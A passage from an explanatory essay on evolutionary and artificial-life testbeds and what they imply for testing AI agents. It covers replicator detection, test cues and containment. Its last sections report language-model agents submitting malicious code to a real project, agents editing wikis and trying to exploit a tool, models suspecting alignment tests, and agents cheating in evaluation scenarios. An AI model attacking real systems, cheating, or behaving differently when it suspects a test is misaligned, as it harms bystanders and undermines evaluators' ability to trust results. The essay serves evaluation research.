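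Lu and colleagues describe this behaviour as rudimentary agriculture, tool use and communication. The changes to the land are the clearest of the three. The evidence for communication is that agents' actions became more sensitive to incoming messages over time, which doesn't show that the messages carried useful information. With 256 agents, this sensitivity stayed near zero. Any message to a robot changes its program, so an agent could benefit from a robot without planning. Lu and colleagues suggest switching communication off in future experiments, which would help settle both points.

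Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues at Harvard's Kempner Institute built much larger worlds for *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025). They used grids of up to 1,024 by 1,024 cells and populations of more than 60,000 agents. Each agent needs water, energy and "biomass", the material for building offspring. Every action uses water and energy. An agent can kill others in front of it and eat what they leave behind.

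The networks have only 10,000 to 25,000 parameters, which change only by mutation when an agent reproduces. All agents can sense their own supplies and the resources in their cell. Some can also sense compass direction, and some see a seven-by-seven patch of the map.

Early in a typical run, agents on dry land die of thirst while those in the water multiply. Later the food in the water runs low, and agents benefit from travelling inland and returning. Agents with a compass evolved these journeys much more reliably than agents without one, and those with vision became better at finding food and attacking. All of this happened more consistently in large worlds. The institute's own account, *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), explains that in small worlds an early accident or a harmful mutation could wipe out a useful behaviour, while large populations had time to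 recover.

These agents have no memory, so they can't learn during their lives. But an agent can sense how much water it is carrying, and a fixed rule such as "go inland when full and back towards the sea when low" would be enough for a round trip. This kind of steering, which Demski calls control, makes the agents inner optimizers only in the weak sense. JaxLife's networks do have memory and could in principle adapt to experience, but Lu and colleagues don't test whether they do.

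Both worlds have much built in, including eating, sensing and a single action that makes a mutated copy, so they can't be used to study how replication begins. They are better suited to finding out which conditions favour a behaviour, and the Kempner team hopes they will eventually provide "virtual lab rats" for research on intelligence. Even for that purpose, small testbeds are limited because scale affects what evolves. A run on a 64-by-64 grid takes under an hour, compared with about ten hours on the largest grid, but its results may not match what would evolve in the larger world.

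### Design choices and their costs

The experiments suggest several ways to make a testbed more informative. These are inferences, since most of the experimenters were studying evolution and not how to test agents.

An experimenter can choose a substrate by how often its random programs replicate. Studying replication requires a substrate where this is likely, while an experimenter who wants to study other behaviour without a takeover might prefer a language like SUBLEQ or the replicator-free automaton of Cotler and colleagues. Even where random programs rarely replicate, a replicator can take over once it is present, as hand-written ones did in SUBLEQ.

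Measuring low odds is also expensive. If *n* random programs include no replicator, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, because at that rate the chance of finding none is

(1 − 3/*n*)ⁿ ≈ 0.05

Finding no replicators in a billion tries shows only that they are probably rarer than one in 333 million. A soup of 131,072 programs that runs for 16,000 epochs has about two billion chances to produce a replicator, so at that rate it would produce about six.

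Testing programs directly for replication gives earlier warning than waiting for replicators to take over. The detector that Knierim and colleagues use needs 45 test runs per program, so checking both programs after every interaction takes 90. Checking a random sample takes far fewer runs overall. If 1% of the programs in a soup are replicators, a sample of 300 will include at least one about 95% of the time. That takes 13,500 test runs, about a fifth as many as the interactions in one epoch of a 131,072-program soup. But the sample would almost certainly miss the first replicator, and the detector misses some kinds of replicator.

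Removing test cues, such as the register in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, is hard because nobody can list them all. An experimenter can vary each suspected cue separately and see whether behaviour changes, but a program may respond only to a combination, and ten cues with two settings each give 1,024 combinations. Measuring individuals in the running population avoids this problem, as when Ofria tracked replication rates along Avida lineages. However, conditions differ between individuals, so the measurements are noisier, and a harmful individual may act before anyone removes it.

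Lineage records let experimenters trace when a behaviour appeared and what it depended on, which is why the evolution of EQU is unusually well understood. But a Kempner agent's network takes up 20 to 50 kilobytes, so saving every network in a run with a hundred million births would need 2 to 5 terabytes. Saving only a record of each agent's parent and the random seed that produced its mutations would take far less space. The experimenter could then rebuild any network by repeating the mutations from the first ancestor, though this would take extra computing time.

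Finally, experimenters should watch the simulated world as well as the score. By watching his falling towers, Krcah discovered what they were doing. In JaxLife, a measure of energy use would have shown a rise and a fall, but only the map shows the strips of farmland. *DIRT*, by Wang, Van Amburg and colleagues, describes a Kempner simulator with tools for this, including a three-dimensional viewer, lineage tracking and behavioural assays, which are standard tests of how agents act.

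A million-cell world that runs for two million steps passes through about two trillion cell states, too many for anyone to watch. Automated measures can pick out moments for a person to inspect, but they can miss whatever their designers didn't expect. An assay can also contain cues that distinguish it from the ordinary simulation.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as commands to run or web pages to open. Unlike anything that evolved in a soup, it starts the test having learned about computers, simulations and safety tests from a vast amount of human writing. Cannell warned that a highly capable AI trained on much of the internet could be difficult to contain, and that its awareness of simulations could spoil the test.

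The protection Ray described is also weaker here. A model's output is only text until another program acts on it, but an agent's software is built to act on it, often on a real computer. One of Cannell's critics expected containment to fail when a model talked someone in the laboratory into giving it internet access. In a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026, the agent already had that access. According to the institute's October report, a model from Anthropic submitted malicious code to a real software project without having to break out of anything. In replays, telling the model that its target was a real person uninvolved in the test did not make attacks less frequent, so a belief that nothing was real can't fully explain what it did.

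There have been other such cases. Willison (2026) created a weblog label for "accidental cyberattacks" in August to keep track of them, and in October quoted the Wikimedia Foundation's finding that "rogue" OpenAI agents had edited its wikis and tried unsuccessfully to exploit a note-taking tool.

Cutting off the internet would prevent this kind of harm, but a test without it looks less like ordinary work. A simulated internet would help, though any flaw in it could be a cue that the situation is a test. As with the simbox, better containment may make the test less valid.

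An Avida organism could respond to a test only through a cue that its ancestors had met, whereas a language model can recognize a new kind of test from general knowledge. Recent models already suspect tests often. In December 2026 the UK institute reported that an early version of a newer Anthropic model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't prove that suspicion changed the model's behavior. But at that rate, only about 20 of 500 test runs would be free of suspicion, leaving little to compare with.

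The closest equivalent to Ofria's remedy is to monitor agents in ordinary use. This avoids the artificial setting but exposes real people and systems to whatever the agents do.

Results for one model can also be a poor guide to another. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for AI agents in 25 scenarios, ranging from 0.8% to 62.8% of runs depending on the model. Two models from the same company, Google, had rates of 8.0% and 62.8%. A low rate is encouraging, but the model may cheat more often when it doesn't suspect a test.
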